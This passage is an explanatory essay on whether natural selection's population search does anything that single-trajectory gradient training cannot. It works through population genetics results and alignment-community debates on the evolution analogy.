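# Population search versus single-trajectory gradient training

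## What is a population search, and what is a single training trajectory?

Natural selection and neural network training both produce complicated things that work, through many small changes and without anyone designing the result. Natural selection changes a population, a set of coexisting variants whose relative numbers can shift. Training usually changes a single neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It adjusts the weights step by step until the function's outputs are good. People who compare the two processes disagree about whether a population can do something that no single changing set of weights can, or is only biology's way of taking the same kind of step.

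### Selection on a population

Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differential reproduction. The members of a population must differ, their copies or offspring must resemble them, and some variants must leave more descendants than others, so that their share of the population grows. Biologists call a variant's expected number of descendants its fitness.

Suppose a dish holds a little antibiotic and 1,000 bacteria, 900 of type A and 100 of type B. In each generation, an A leaves one descendant on average and a B leaves 1.1. After one generation there are 900 As and 110 Bs, so B's share has risen from 10% to 10.9%. After 24 generations, B is in the majority. The proportions changed without any individual bacterium improving. Occasionally, a copying error (a mutation) also produced a new type, which selection could then make more or less common.

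Evolution carries forward a distribution of variants, meaning which ones exist and how common each one is. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) describes how this works for animals that learn. The members of a generation go through many billions of learning steps between them, then die, and what they learned is lost. Only a slight change in the balance of traits remains. Pope, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), used this contrast to argue that the sudden rise of human civilisation is a poor guide to how AI abilities will grow.

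### One set of weights

Gradient training carries something else forward. A loss function measures how badly the network does on some data, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in the space of weights in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which in one refinement or another trains nearly all large networks, estimates the gradient on a small random batch of data and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

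new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step.

For example, suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are currently (1, 1), and the batch holds one example, with inputs (1, 2) and correct answer 5. The network outputs 3, so its error is −2. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 2 and its gradient is the error times the inputs, or (−2, −4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are (1.2, 1.4), which raise the output to 4 and lower the loss to 0.5. The second weight moved twice as far as the first because its input was twice as large, and calculating both changes did not require trying any alternative weights.

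The next batch has inputs (2, 1) and correct answer 3. The network outputs 3.8, the gradient is (1.6, 0.8), and the weights move to (1.04, 1.32). This improves the output on the new example but undoes some of the progress on the old one, where the output falls back to 3.68. "Stochastic" refers to this variation in the updates from batch to batch.

A population search could improve the model in the first example without using a gradient. It could start with 100 models, 25 at each of four settings of the weights: (1.1, 1.1), (0.9, 1.1), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9). Their outputs are 3.3, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.7. The search deletes the 25 worst models and replaces them with copies of the best. This improves the average weights from (1, 1) to (1.05, 1.05), although none of the 100 models has those weights. Half are at (1.1, 1.1), and a quarter are at each of (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9). If the data later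 changed so that a low first weight became useful, 25 models would already have one.

SGD keeps only one set of weights and computes each new set from the last. The path those weights take through training is a single trajectory. Many practical versions of SGD also store running averages of past gradients, but these summarize earlier steps and are not candidates to replace the current weights. A different random order of batches would have produced a different trajectory, but that trajectory doesn't exist alongside the actual one during the run, so it can't replace it.

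### Models, parts and answers

In machine learning, "population" can refer to models, the parts of one model, or the answers one model gives, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

The 100 models above are a population in the ordinary sense, since many sets of weights exist at once and each gets its own score. But a single network also contains many neurons, small units that each have their own incoming and outgoing weights, and these can gain or lose influence on the output during training. In the discussion of a 2026 post on selection, *Optimisation*, one reader suggested that gradient descent might work by putting selection pressure on circuits that the random starting weights already contain. Another replied that, as far as they knew, this was false. The suggestion places the population inside a single network, so the fact that gradient descent trains only one network does not refute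 it.

Sampling several answers from one model is different from sampling several models. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one set of weights can produce sixteen different answers to the same question. *Iterative RandOpt*, which classifies several training methods by where they search, makes this distinction. Methods such as PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning (training on scores), draw several completions from the current model. The weights of that one network still follow a single trajectory, however many answers it writes at each step. Other methods make randomly perturbed copies of the model itself and score those, so sixteen samples are sixteen networks.

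A population can also be made up of answers. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes systems such as AlphaEvolve and EvoPrompt, which maintain a collection of "artifacts" such as programs or prompts. A language model repeatedly mutates and recombines the artifacts, and evaluators keep the better results. This process has all three ingredients of natural selection, with artifacts in place of organisms, and the model that writes them need not change. The post contrasts these systems with others that repeatedly edit a single artifact, so the distinction between a population and a single trajectory applies to answers as well as to weights.

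### What would make the population essential

A single walker is any process that holds one variant at a time. A population is essential to a result if a single walker cannot reach that result, or cannot hold it, however long it runs. The population is incidental if a single walker can reach and hold the same result, even if it does so more slowly or with more noise.

The balance of males and females in many species may be an example of something that only a population search can produce. Whichever sex is rarer has more offspring per head, so selection keeps pulling the ratio back towards balance, whereas a lone variant has no ratio to balance. But a population can also resemble a single trajectory, if its organisms are nearly identical and mutations are so rare that each one either takes over or dies out before the next appears. A record of which type was dominant at each time would then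 look just like the path of one variant changing step by step.

An experiment to test the effect of a population should keep the same source of new variants and the same way of scoring them, but maintain only one variant at a time instead of many. Comparing evolution with SGD is a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways. Many organisms recombine their genes through sex, which networks don't do. DNA is made of discrete letters, while weights vary continuously. Most importantly, SGD uses a gradient to improve the network, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they help the organism. If evolved creatures and trained networks turn out differently, any of these differences could be the reason.

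A dispute in biology also shows the risk of settling the matter by definition. The Gaia hypothesis holds that life and its non-living surroundings form one system, which tends to keep the Earth habitable. As *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) recounts, Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that there is only one Gaia and that it has no daughter planets. Without a population or reproduction, Gaia by definition cannot evolve. Later theorists tried to get around this objection by replacing reproduction with persistence, so that a pattern counts if it lasts, whether or not it does so by making copies. Some single plants come close to this, such as the aspen grove Pando, which is at least thousands of years old.

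The Dawkins and Gould objection is fine as a rule for using the word "evolve", but it doesn't show that a lone system could never come to look well adapted by some other route. Similarly, if selection requires a population by definition, then plain SGD is not selection, but we can't infer from this what kind of network SGD will produce.

### The opening positions

A commenter on another essay by Pope, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), contrasted an individual with a population in a bracketed aside. Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, partly on the grounds that natural selection "trained" humans for reproductive success and got creatures who want other things. The commenter thought this comparison between evolution and AI training had value but conceded that it was imprecise, writing that SGD is more like "a single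 individual deciding how to evolve" than like a population that avoids relatively bad approaches.

The image is right that the change to the weights is calculated from those same weights. But no organism can work out how its number of descendants would change with each letter of its DNA, and "deciding" overstates what following a slope involves. Neither the commenter nor Pope based their case on the population. The commenter gave the concession little weight, and went on to say that evolution and gradient descent both make tiny tweaks over a very long run. Pope answered that evolution is so different mechanically from deep learning that its outcomes are nearly useless for predicting how AI training will go. But his main argument was that a training run should be compared to a human lifetime, and that from one lifetime to the next, evolution only adjusts what the learning rewards.

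The 2026 post *Optimisation* divides processes that are good at reaching some outcome into "selective" and "predictive" ones, and warns against mistaking the first kind for the second. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic are selective, because they did not foresee the drug, while a hacker who plans a break-in is predictive. The post's table of examples lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective. One reader objected that selection needs a varied population and a cull, while gradient descent has "no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition, really", or at least not in any straightforward way.

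Oliver Sourbut, who had earlier published a proof that natural selection takes gradient steps under some restrictive assumptions, replied that natural selection and gradient descent are the same "with a squint". Both search a very high-dimensional space locally, with little or no foresight. One can also view gradient descent as selecting among all possible local steps according to the estimated slope of the loss. Sourbut thinks the practical differences lie in how a process proposes and promotes candidates.

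Sourbut's description holds up as mathematics. In the two-weight example, the step to (1.2, 1.4) lowers the loss more than any other step of the same length that SGD could have taken from (1, 1). But SGD never generated the other steps or scored them individually, and none of them left copies or remained available for later use. There is heredity, since each set of weights inherits almost everything from the last, but the variation is hypothetical and there is no differential reproduction. I think most biologists would therefore say that the objecting reader has the mechanism right. The exchange didn't get far on whether this affects the outcome, though the reader pointed to experiments in which a population method and gradient descent affected a language model differently.

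By contrast, another participant in the thread pointed out that natural selection has no way to maintain variation, except when being rare is itself an advantage. Selection uses variation up, as in the dish of bacteria, where B's success eventually leaves only Bs. On this view, a population is close to a single point once selection has finished, and how much the population adds depends on how fast new variants arrive.

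In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe natural selection and gradient descent as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. The most important difference they know of is the width of the information bottleneck. Natural selection gains a handful of bits per generation, and all its information about building a human has to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. For every batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of billions or trillions of weights would have altered the predictions.

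Yudkowsky and Soares think this matters for character as well as for speed. Genes that build real friends are a compact way of making creatures that look like good friends, and a process with little space favours compact solutions. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so they would not expect it to arrive at real friendliness even in a copy of the ancestral human environment. In a footnote, they grant that natural selection has one advantage, which is that it can try entirely different ways for genes to construct an organism, while gradient descent fills in numbers within a fixed structure.

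A gradient with a billion numbers doesn't mean the model has learned a billion bits. A batch of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 130,000 contains at most about 17 million bits, and much of that is predictable or useless. But 17 million is so much more than a handful that the claim holds even if most of those bits are useless.

However, the bottleneck depends partly on population size. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, which collects classical results in genetics, treats selection as a noisy channel from the environment to the population. The information gained per generation is at most ½ ln(1 + SNR) nats, or about 1.44 bits per nat. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, depends on the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals whose breeding counts. In a small population, luck in who reproduces outweighs differences in fitness. A bigger population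 raises the limit, but only logarithmically. If the ratio grows in proportion to the population, a thousand times as many organisms raise the limit by at most 5 bits per generation. Adding organisms therefore won't bring selection close to the amount of information a gradient delivers to a single set of weights.

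## When does an evolving population move like a single walker?

A population resembles a single trajectory when mutations are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. How rare they must be depends on the size of the population.

### One mutation at a time

Most new mutations die out, including most of the helpful ones. A mutation starts in a single organism, and if that organism happens to leave no offspring, the mutation is gone however useful it was. The chance that it ends up in every member of the population instead is its fixation probability. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for this, for a population of N organisms in which each new generation draws its parents at random in proportion to their fitness. If the mutation changes fitness by a fraction s, then

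fixation probability = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a large population, a mutation with a small reproductive advantage s has a probability of about 2s of taking over. One that gives its carriers 1% more offspring takes over about 2% of the time and otherwise disappears. A mutation with no effect takes over with probability 1/N, where N is the population size. A harmful mutation with s = −0.01 has about a 0.3% chance of taking over in a population of 100, a third of the neutral rate, but practically never takes over in a population of 10,000.

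The factor of 2 in 2s depends on how the organisms reproduce. Servajean and Bitbol (2022) point out in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* that the limit is s rather than 2s in the Moran model, where one organism reproduces and one dies at a time. The Moran model differs from the model that gives 2s in how much luck affects the number of offspring.

A population behaves like a single variant in the regime biologists call "strong selection, weak mutation" (SSWM). Franke and Krug (2012), in *Evolutionary accessibility in tunably rugged fitness landscapes*, give two conditions for it. The first is that Nμ is far below 1, where μ is the mutation rate per genome, so new mutants are rare in the population as a whole. The second is that Ns is far above 1, so fitness differences outweigh chance and harmful mutations quickly disappear.

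Under these conditions, one genotype (a complete genetic sequence) describes the whole population. If a genotype has L sites with two possible states each, there are 2^L possible genotypes, and each has L neighbours that differ from it at one site. When a mutation takes over, the population moves to a neighbouring genotype, which under strong selection always has higher fitness. This process is an adaptive walk, which Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, describe as a genetically uniform population climbing in single mutational steps. The walk stops at a local peak, where no single mutation increases fitness.

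Suppose beneficial mutations in bacteria each have s = 0.01 and arise at a rate of 10^−7 per bacterium per generation. In a population of 10^4, a beneficial mutation arises about every 1,000 generations. Only one in fifty avoids being lost by chance while it is still rare, so a successful one arises about every 50,000 generations.

The takeover, or sweep, begins with one mutant to about N = 10,000 ordinary bacteria and ends with about 10,000 mutants to one ordinary bacterium. The ratio of mutants to ordinary bacteria therefore has to grow by a factor of N². At s = 1% growth per generation, that takes about (2/s) ln N generations, or 1,800. No sweep is under way about 96% of the time, and during that time a single walker describes the population well.

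In a population of 10^7, a mutation that could take over on its own arises about once every 50 generations, but it needs about 3,200 generations to sweep through the population. More than 60 others like it arise in that time. Because these bacteria don't exchange genes, the mutations compete instead of combining, which biologists call clonal interference, and a single genotype no longer describes the population.

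The expected number of rivals per sweep is the rate of successful mutations times the length of a sweep, or 4NU ln N, where U is the beneficial mutation rate. The advantage s cancels out because stronger selection makes sweeps shorter but lets more mutations succeed. With the value of U used here, the expected number reaches one at a population of about 200,000.

Franke and Krug also describe a regime in which mutations are plentiful and the population still stays close to one point. The population is so large that every possible single mutant appears in each generation, while double mutants almost never do, and selection is so strong that the best mutant dominates the next generation. The population then always moves to its fittest neighbour, like a "greedy" walker. A large supply of mutations is therefore compatible with a single walker, as long as the best mutant in one batch takes over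 before the next batch arrives. The 10^7 bacteria don't meet this condition, because a mutant with a 1% advantage needs thousands of generations to take over.

### One parent and one offspring

If a population is almost always uniform, a computer can simulate it without storing more than one organism. Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, turned the SSWM regime into an algorithm of this kind. It holds one string of n bits. At each step it makes a copy with a random change, calculates the difference in fitness, Δf, and replaces the original with the copy with probability

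(1 − e^(−2βΔf)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔf))

This is Kimura's formula with βΔf in place of s, where β is the strength of selection. The N organisms are no longer represented individually, and N appears only as a parameter in the acceptance rule.

The population size N still matters because it sets the odds of accepting a change for the worse. With N = 1, the algorithm accepts every change and wanders at random. As N grows towards infinity, the chance of accepting a loss falls to zero. For finite N, the algorithm is e^(2β(N−1)) times as likely to accept a gain of 1 in fitness as a loss of 1.

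The simplest test problem is OneMax, where the fitness of a string is the number of 1s in it. When a single 0 is left, only one of the n possible bit flips improves the string, and the rest make it worse. The algorithm therefore makes progress only if it accepts improvements about n times as readily as losses. With 1,000 bits and β = 0.1, this requires N to be at least 36. Paixão and colleagues proved that the threshold is sharp. If Nβ is at least ½ ln(11n), the expected time to reach the top grows no faster than (n log n)/β. If Nβ falls short of ½ ln n by any constant factor, the time becomes exponential.

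Franke and Krug explain that when mutations are rare, the long-run probability of finding a population at a given genotype is proportional to e^(λNF), where N is the population size, F is the genotype's fitness, and λ is 1 or 2 depending on the model of reproduction. The probabilities of a physical system's states follow the same law, with N as the inverse temperature and fitness as negative energy. A hot system often moves to states of higher energy, while a cold one rarely does. A large population behaves like a cold system and seldom moves to genotypes of lower fitness.

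Larger (colder) populations don't always do better in the short run. Servajean and Bitbol generated many random fitness landscapes with three sites and measured the average height of the first peak that a population reached from a random start. In only about 40% of the landscapes with more than one peak did this average rise steadily with population size, as expected. In about 30%, it was highest at some intermediate size, because small populations sometimes accept a harmful mutation and so escape the slope of a low peak. In the long run, however, average fitness always rises with population size N.

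A single walker with the right acceptance rule reproduces all these effects of population size, so they are incidental for this comparison, and the population is needed only to explain the rule.

Kimura's rule also accepts large gains more readily than small ones. Paixão and colleagues compared their SSWM algorithm, which uses this rule, with the standard (1+1) EA, which accepts every change that doesn't lower fitness. On an artificial problem called Balance, fitness rises steeply in one direction and gently in another, and going too far in the gentle direction leads into a trap. The (1+1) EA takes both kinds of step equally readily and needs more than exponential time in √n on average. With suitable settings, SSWM almost always finishes in polynomial time because it accepts the steep steps far more often. Balance suits SSWM unusually well, so the size of the gap is no guide to ordinary problems.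 Still, SSWM favours the steepest direction here by only ever comparing two strings, whereas a gradient method calculates that direction.

### From random mutations to the gradient

The connection is exact in continuous space, at least in a limit. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studied a procedure that holds a single neural network and never calculates a gradient. At each step it adds to every weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β is an explicit inverse temperature, and otherwise goes back to the old weights.

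The gradient appears because mutations in opposite directions are equally likely to occur but not equally likely to be accepted. Suppose a network has one weight, the loss rises by 1 for each unit of weight, and each mutation is either +0.01 or −0.01. With β = 10, the procedure always keeps the downhill change but keeps the uphill one only 90.5% of the time, so the average movement per attempt is about 0.0005 downhill. If the slope is twice as steep, the procedure keeps the uphill change only 82% of the time, and the average movement nearly doubles.

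With many weights the same thing happens in every direction at once. As the mutations shrink, the average movement approaches

change in weights per step = −(βσ²/2) × gradient of the loss

This is gradient descent with a constant learning rate of βσ²/2, plus white noise that is equally strong in all directions and independent from one step to the next. In the one-weight example, the noise is so large that a typical accepted change is about twenty times the average movement, and the drift takes roughly 400 attempts to overtake the random wandering.

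The result changes if the procedure accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. It then accepts about half of all small mutations, however gentle the slope, so the average movement still points down the gradient but has the same length everywhere. Whitelam and colleagues compare this to gradient clipping, which limits the length of training steps.

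They tested the zero-temperature version on a 90-weight network learning to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of the corresponding gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. Larger mutations broke the match, although networks could still learn if the mutations were only somewhat too large. At a finite temperature, the noise was much greater, and single runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent. Only their average agreed with it.

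These are tiny networks on an easy task. The proof covers any architecture, but it doesn't establish how small the mutations must be for a particular one, which probably depends on the network and the problem. The hundreds of runs measure the average behaviour of one run. They aren't a population search, because no run competes with another or replaces it. Whitelam and colleagues write that "a population of individuals is not required", and that more complicated evolutionary methods, with communicating populations or changes to the structure of the network, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

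The same argument works for Kimura's rule. When Ns is large, a small improvement spreads through the whole population with probability 2s, and a harmful change dies out. If the genome were a list of continuous numbers and mutations were equally likely in all directions, the parts of the steps perpendicular to the fitness gradient would cancel, and the average step would again be proportional to the gradient.

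### Sourbut's proof

Oliver Sourbut's proof, which came up in the discussion of *Optimisation*, starts from biology and makes fewer demands on the details. In its first model, a parent divides into a perfect clone and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The fitter one is more likely to win, but the exact rule doesn't matter as long as a greater advantage never lowers the chance of winning. A "step" is the change made by the next mutant that wins. The proof needs six assumptions:

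1. Each genome has a fixed fitness.
2. A genome is a list of continuous numbers, and the length of the list never changes.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are infinitesimally small.
5. The population has only one or two members.
6. Organisms don't exchange or recombine genes.

Every mutation that leans to one side of the gradient has an equally likely mirror image that leans equally far to the other side. Both have the same effect on fitness, so they are equally likely to be selected, and their sideways parts cancel on average. Uphill mutations are selected more often than downhill ones, so the expected step points exactly in the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

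Sourbut acknowledged that none of the six assumptions is wholly true of real organisms, and described what happens when they fail. If mutations favour some directions, the average step leans towards those directions. If mutations have a finite size, the process depends on the fitness differences those mutations produce instead of the exact slope. DNA isn't continuous, so strictly it has no gradient, though one can still compare neighbouring sequences.

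The SSWM regime relaxes the fifth assumption, which looks like the most restrictive. If each mutation takes over or disappears before the next one arises, the parent in the proof can represent a uniform population of any size, and the chance of winning becomes the fixation probability. In the earlier example, this condition holds for the population of 10^4 bacteria but not for the one of 10^7.

A second model lets many mutations spread at once. It drops the last two assumptions but adds the assumption that genes eventually mix throughout the population, so that it never splits into separate species. Sourbut divides the genome into a fixed part, which every organism shares, and mutations "in flight", which have neither taken over nor died out. Because organisms exchange genes, two useful mutations from different lineages can end up in the same descendant. Because the mutations are infinitesimal,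 none of them alters the advantage of another, so each one's fate depends only on its own effect on fitness. The sum of the mutations that become fixed therefore again points along the gradient on average.

If the 10^7 bacteria mixed their genes freely, the 60 or so overlapping sweeps could all succeed, and the shared part of the genome would still trace a single path. The population would contain a great deal of variety at any moment, but this would not affect the average direction of travel. The walker picture can fail in an asexual population because good mutations in different lineages can't be combined, and mixing removes that obstacle. This argument is only a sketch, and it relies on the infinitesimal limit more heavily than the first proof does. When real mutations change one another's effects, as they often do, a mutation's fate depends on which others are spreading at the same time.

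### The dispute over "equivalence"

Sourbut called natural selection under these conditions "mathematically equivalent" to an implementation of SGD. The commenter nostalgebraist objected that an equivalence proof should show that two things are exactly the same under the stated conditions, and that this one showed only that selection behaves somewhat like gradient descent with noise.

The noise in SGD comes from the data, so it moves the weights in some directions more than others. Suppose that half the training examples push two weights up together and the other half push both down, so that the average gradient for these weights is zero. A random batch will usually contain more examples of one kind than the other, so SGD will move both weights up or both down, never one up and the other down. In Sourbut's model, by contrast, the two weights have no effect on true fitness, so selection does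 not favor any change in them and they drift independently.

Sourbut replied that the randomness of selection could also come from sampling. Organisms compete in particular circumstances, such as a dry or cold year, and fitness is an average over these. A particular year could favour two traits together, as a batch does, and geneticists do find correlations among traits.

This is a fair point about nature, but it only partly fixes the proof. If a single small mutation competes with its parent in a dry year, the year only slightly affects the outcome, and the randomness of the mutation affects it much more. The correlation becomes strong only if the same conditions last through many mutations or if many mutants compete under them at once. The white noise in Whitelam and colleagues' result has the same problem, and their loss didn't involve random batches anyway.

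In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic describe an algorithm that generates N small random changes to a network, scores them all on the same batch of data and keeps the best. They proved that as N grows and the steps shrink, the chosen change approaches the SGD step for that batch, including its batch noise. They present the method as an extension of SSWM-style genetics, although choosing the best of many simultaneous mutants is closer to Franke and Krug's greedy regime.

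Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that in more than about 100 dimensions, coming within even 30 degrees of the gradient would take an unrealistic number of mutants. They nevertheless trained a network of 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits with only 20 candidates per step, and it passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps. The best of 20 random directions in a space that large is typically about 89 degrees from the gradient, so the network learned from steps that barely pointed downhill. They argue that this can work because SGD's own steps vary so much. In their tests, steps from different batches of four images were most often about 80 degrees apart. The experiment is good evidence that crude selection can train a network, but it doesn't show that selection with 20 candidates takes the same path as SGD.

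A second objection was about step size. SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that doesn't depend on the gradient, whereas Sourbut's proof allows the learning rate to vary with the steepness of the slope. Sourbut thought this objection was too strict, since popular optimisers such as Adam also adjust the step size, and doubted that the differences between optimisers mattered for the conclusions people want to draw from evolution. Nostalgebraist replied that people keep inventing optimisers because the differences do matter. For example, Adam is much faster than plain SGD, and the two find solutions with different characteristics.

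Whitelam and colleagues had, in effect, already resolved part of this argument. Their finite-temperature rule gives a constant learning rate, and their zero-temperature rule gives steps whose average length does not depend on the slope. The objection therefore applies to the general proof, but not to every selection rule.

Nostalgebraist's broadest complaint was that the result is nearly inevitable. If mutations are infinitesimal and equally likely in all directions, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so any average movement has to depend on it. By that standard, almost every optimiser that searches locally without calculating curvature would be equivalent to gradient descent. The infinitesimal limit also removes real differences. SGD works well with fairly large steps, and its step never depends on the curvature of the loss, whereas a process that tries mutations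 of finite size does respond to curvature.

This is a strong argument against the word "equivalence", and Sourbut later partly conceded it. In a retrospective, Sourbut called the criticism about noise and step size the most attentive the post had received, and accepted that "SGD" without qualification might mislead. Sourbut instead claimed that the models belong to the broader class of stochastic gradient methods.

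That claim is sound for the first model, but whether the result is surprising matters little for comparing populations with single trajectories. If almost any unbiased local search climbs the gradient on average, a population alone is not enough to make evolution move in a different direction from gradient training. Any difference in their results would have to come from something else, such as the noise, the size of the steps or a failure of one of the assumptions.

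Sourbut regards the first assumption, fixed fitness, as the most important. If a trait's fitness depends on how common it is, as with the sex ratio, several variants can persist indefinitely, so evolution doesn't proceed as a sequence of takeovers. Sourbut therefore compared real natural selection to SGD only locally in the original post, and suggested that a population of models training against one another would be a better comparison over longer periods.

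## What can a population do that a single walker cannot?

A single walker can represent a population only while the population's members are nearly all alike. When several variants coexist for long periods, as in the dish of 10^7 bacteria, the population can do things a walker cannot. Some of these only change how fast the population evolves, while others lead to results that a single walker can't represent.

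### Variants that already exist

When a new malaria drug arrives, the parasites inside a treated patient die unless they are resistant. The change they need can be as small as one DNA letter. *Models of adaptation and speciation* (Pennings, 2007) gives the example of a single-letter mutation in the gene dhfr that makes the malaria parasite partly resistant to pyrimethamine. Some parasites may already carry the mutation when the drug arrives, and it then starts to spread at once. Otherwise, the population has to wait for the mutation to occur. Biologists use the term "standing variation" for genetic differences already present in a population.

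A mutation can be present even if it was harmful before the drug, because copying errors keep producing it and selection takes time to remove it. If it arises in Nμ organisms per generation and lowers their fitness by a fraction d, the population contains about Nμ/d carriers on average. With one new mutant every ten generations and a 1% reduction in fitness, the average is about 10 carriers.

Joachim Hermisson and Pennings compared adaptation from existing carriers with adaptation from new mutations in *Soft sweeps* (2005). For organisms with one copy of each gene, their result is approximately

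probability of adapting from standing variation = 1 − (1 + s/d)^(−2Nμ)

where s is the mutation's advantage after the change. The formula applies when d is large enough for selection to outweigh chance. Only the ratio of s to d matters, because a mutation that does less harm beforehand is also more common beforehand, and this makes up for a smaller advantage later.

Suppose again that one new mutant arises every ten generations. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% before the drug and raises it by 10% afterwards has about a 38% chance of spreading from existing carriers, and so does one that lowers fitness by 0.1% and then raises it by 1%. But if there are no carriers, the population waits about 50 generations for a successful copy of the strong mutation and about 500 for a successful copy of the weak one. Standing variation therefore makes the most difference for mutations with small advantages.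 Pennings also points out that a population with standing variation can easily adapt in small steps, while one that waits for new mutations tends to take large ones.

Biologists disagree about how often this happens in nature. Messer and Petrov (2013), in *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps*, argue that the speed at which organisms adapt to pesticides and antibiotics suggests that useful variants are plentiful. They expect many "soft sweeps", in which several copies of a useful mutation spread at the same time, whether the copies were already in the population or arose through repeated new mutations. Schrider and Kern (2017), in *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome*, used machine learning to look for traces of these sweeps in six human populations and concluded that they account for the vast majority of recent human adaptation.

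Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, examined three studies of this kind, in humans, flies and HIV. They found that the methods had extremely high false-positive rates and reported soft sweeps even in data simulated without selection. Both sides accept that a population can adapt from variants it already has, but they disagree about how to interpret the traces in DNA.

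A single walker has no variants in reserve, but it can find the same mutation if it waits long enough. Standing variation therefore mostly saves time. It changes the final outcome only if there is a deadline, as there is for parasites that a drug will soon kill.

### Why extra organisms add less and less

A larger population produces more mutations, so it might seem that it should adapt faster in proportion. Small populations do behave this way. Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, calculate the speed of adaptation, v, which is the rise in average fitness per generation. If beneficial mutations arise at a rate U per organism and each adds s to fitness, the speed in a small population is

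v = NUs²

Each generation, NU beneficial mutations arise. In this model, a fraction s of them (not 2s) escape being lost by chance, and each of those eventually adds s to everyone's fitness, so a population ten times as large adapts ten times as fast.

In a large population without sex, clonal interference breaks this rule. (Desai and Fisher reserve the term for competition between mutations of different strengths.) Most new mutations in such a population arise in organisms much less fit than the fittest ones, and are lost because those organisms' descendants soon die out.

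Desai and Fisher found the speed in this case by working out how far ahead the fittest organisms are. Suppose they have q more beneficial mutations than the average organism. Their lineage takes about (2/qs) ln(Ns) generations to grow into a large part of the population, which raises the average fitness by qs. Meanwhile, the fittest organisms produce a successful mutant with one more beneficial mutation about every (1/qs) ln(s/U) generations. The lead stays steady only if the average rises as fast as the top, which is true when

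q ≈ 2 ln(Ns) / ln(s/U)

v ≈ 2s² ln(Ns) / [ln(s/U)]²

Population size now appears only inside a logarithm. With the earlier bacterial values, s = 0.01 and U = 10^−7, a population of 10^7 has a q of about 2 and gains one 1% improvement about every 580 generations. The proportional rule predicts one every 100 generations. Increasing the population to 10^8 makes adaptation only about 20% faster.

In this calculation, every beneficial mutation has the same effect. Gerrish and Lenski had studied the case in which effects differ. According to Krug's *Statistical Physics of Biological Evolution* (2012), they assumed that of all the mutations that arise during a typical sweep, only the one with the largest advantage survives. If advantages follow an exponential distribution, with small ones common and large ones rare, the largest advantage among 60 mutations is on average 4.7 times a typical one,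 and the largest among 600 is 7 times. The speed of adaptation therefore again grows only with the logarithm of N. Krug adds that experiments with bacteria have confirmed the slowdown, at least qualitatively.

Clonal interference is a drawback of having many lineages, and a walker doesn't need to imitate it. A greedy walker, which takes the best of many mutations at each step, would get much the same benefit from extra trials as an asexual population does, with the same diminishing returns. A sexual population wastes fewer mutations because it can combine its lineages, which a single walker cannot do.

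Mixing genes can also do harm. When a mutation helps alongside some genes and harms alongside others, sex breaks up good combinations as well as making them. Krug notes that this can hold a population on a lower peak for a time that grows exponentially with the population's size.

### Crossing a valley without going down

Sometimes two mutations help only in combination. Suppose mutation X alone lowers fitness by a fraction δ, but X and Y together raise it by s. Biologists call the less fit genotype, with only X, a fitness valley.

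*Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) describes two ways to cross a fitness valley, where mutation X alone lowers fitness but X and Y together raise it. In a small population, X can take over by chance, so the whole population becomes less fit and continues from there. In a large population, selection prevents X from taking over, but new mutations maintain a small minority of organisms with X, and one of them can acquire Y without the majority ever becoming less fit. Biologists call this second route stochastic tunnelling.

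Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys*, calculated how long tunnelling takes. Each generation, X arises in Nμ₀ organisms. The lineage of each one shrinks on average by a fraction δ per generation, so if we add up its members over all generations until it dies out, the total is about 1/δ. Each of these organisms has a chance μ₁ of acquiring Y, and each organism with both mutations has a chance s of founding a lineage that takes over. The expected waiting time is therefore

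τ ≈ δ / (Nμ₀μ₁s)

This holds when δ is much larger than 2√(μ₁s), so that selection usually removes the lineage before Y appears.

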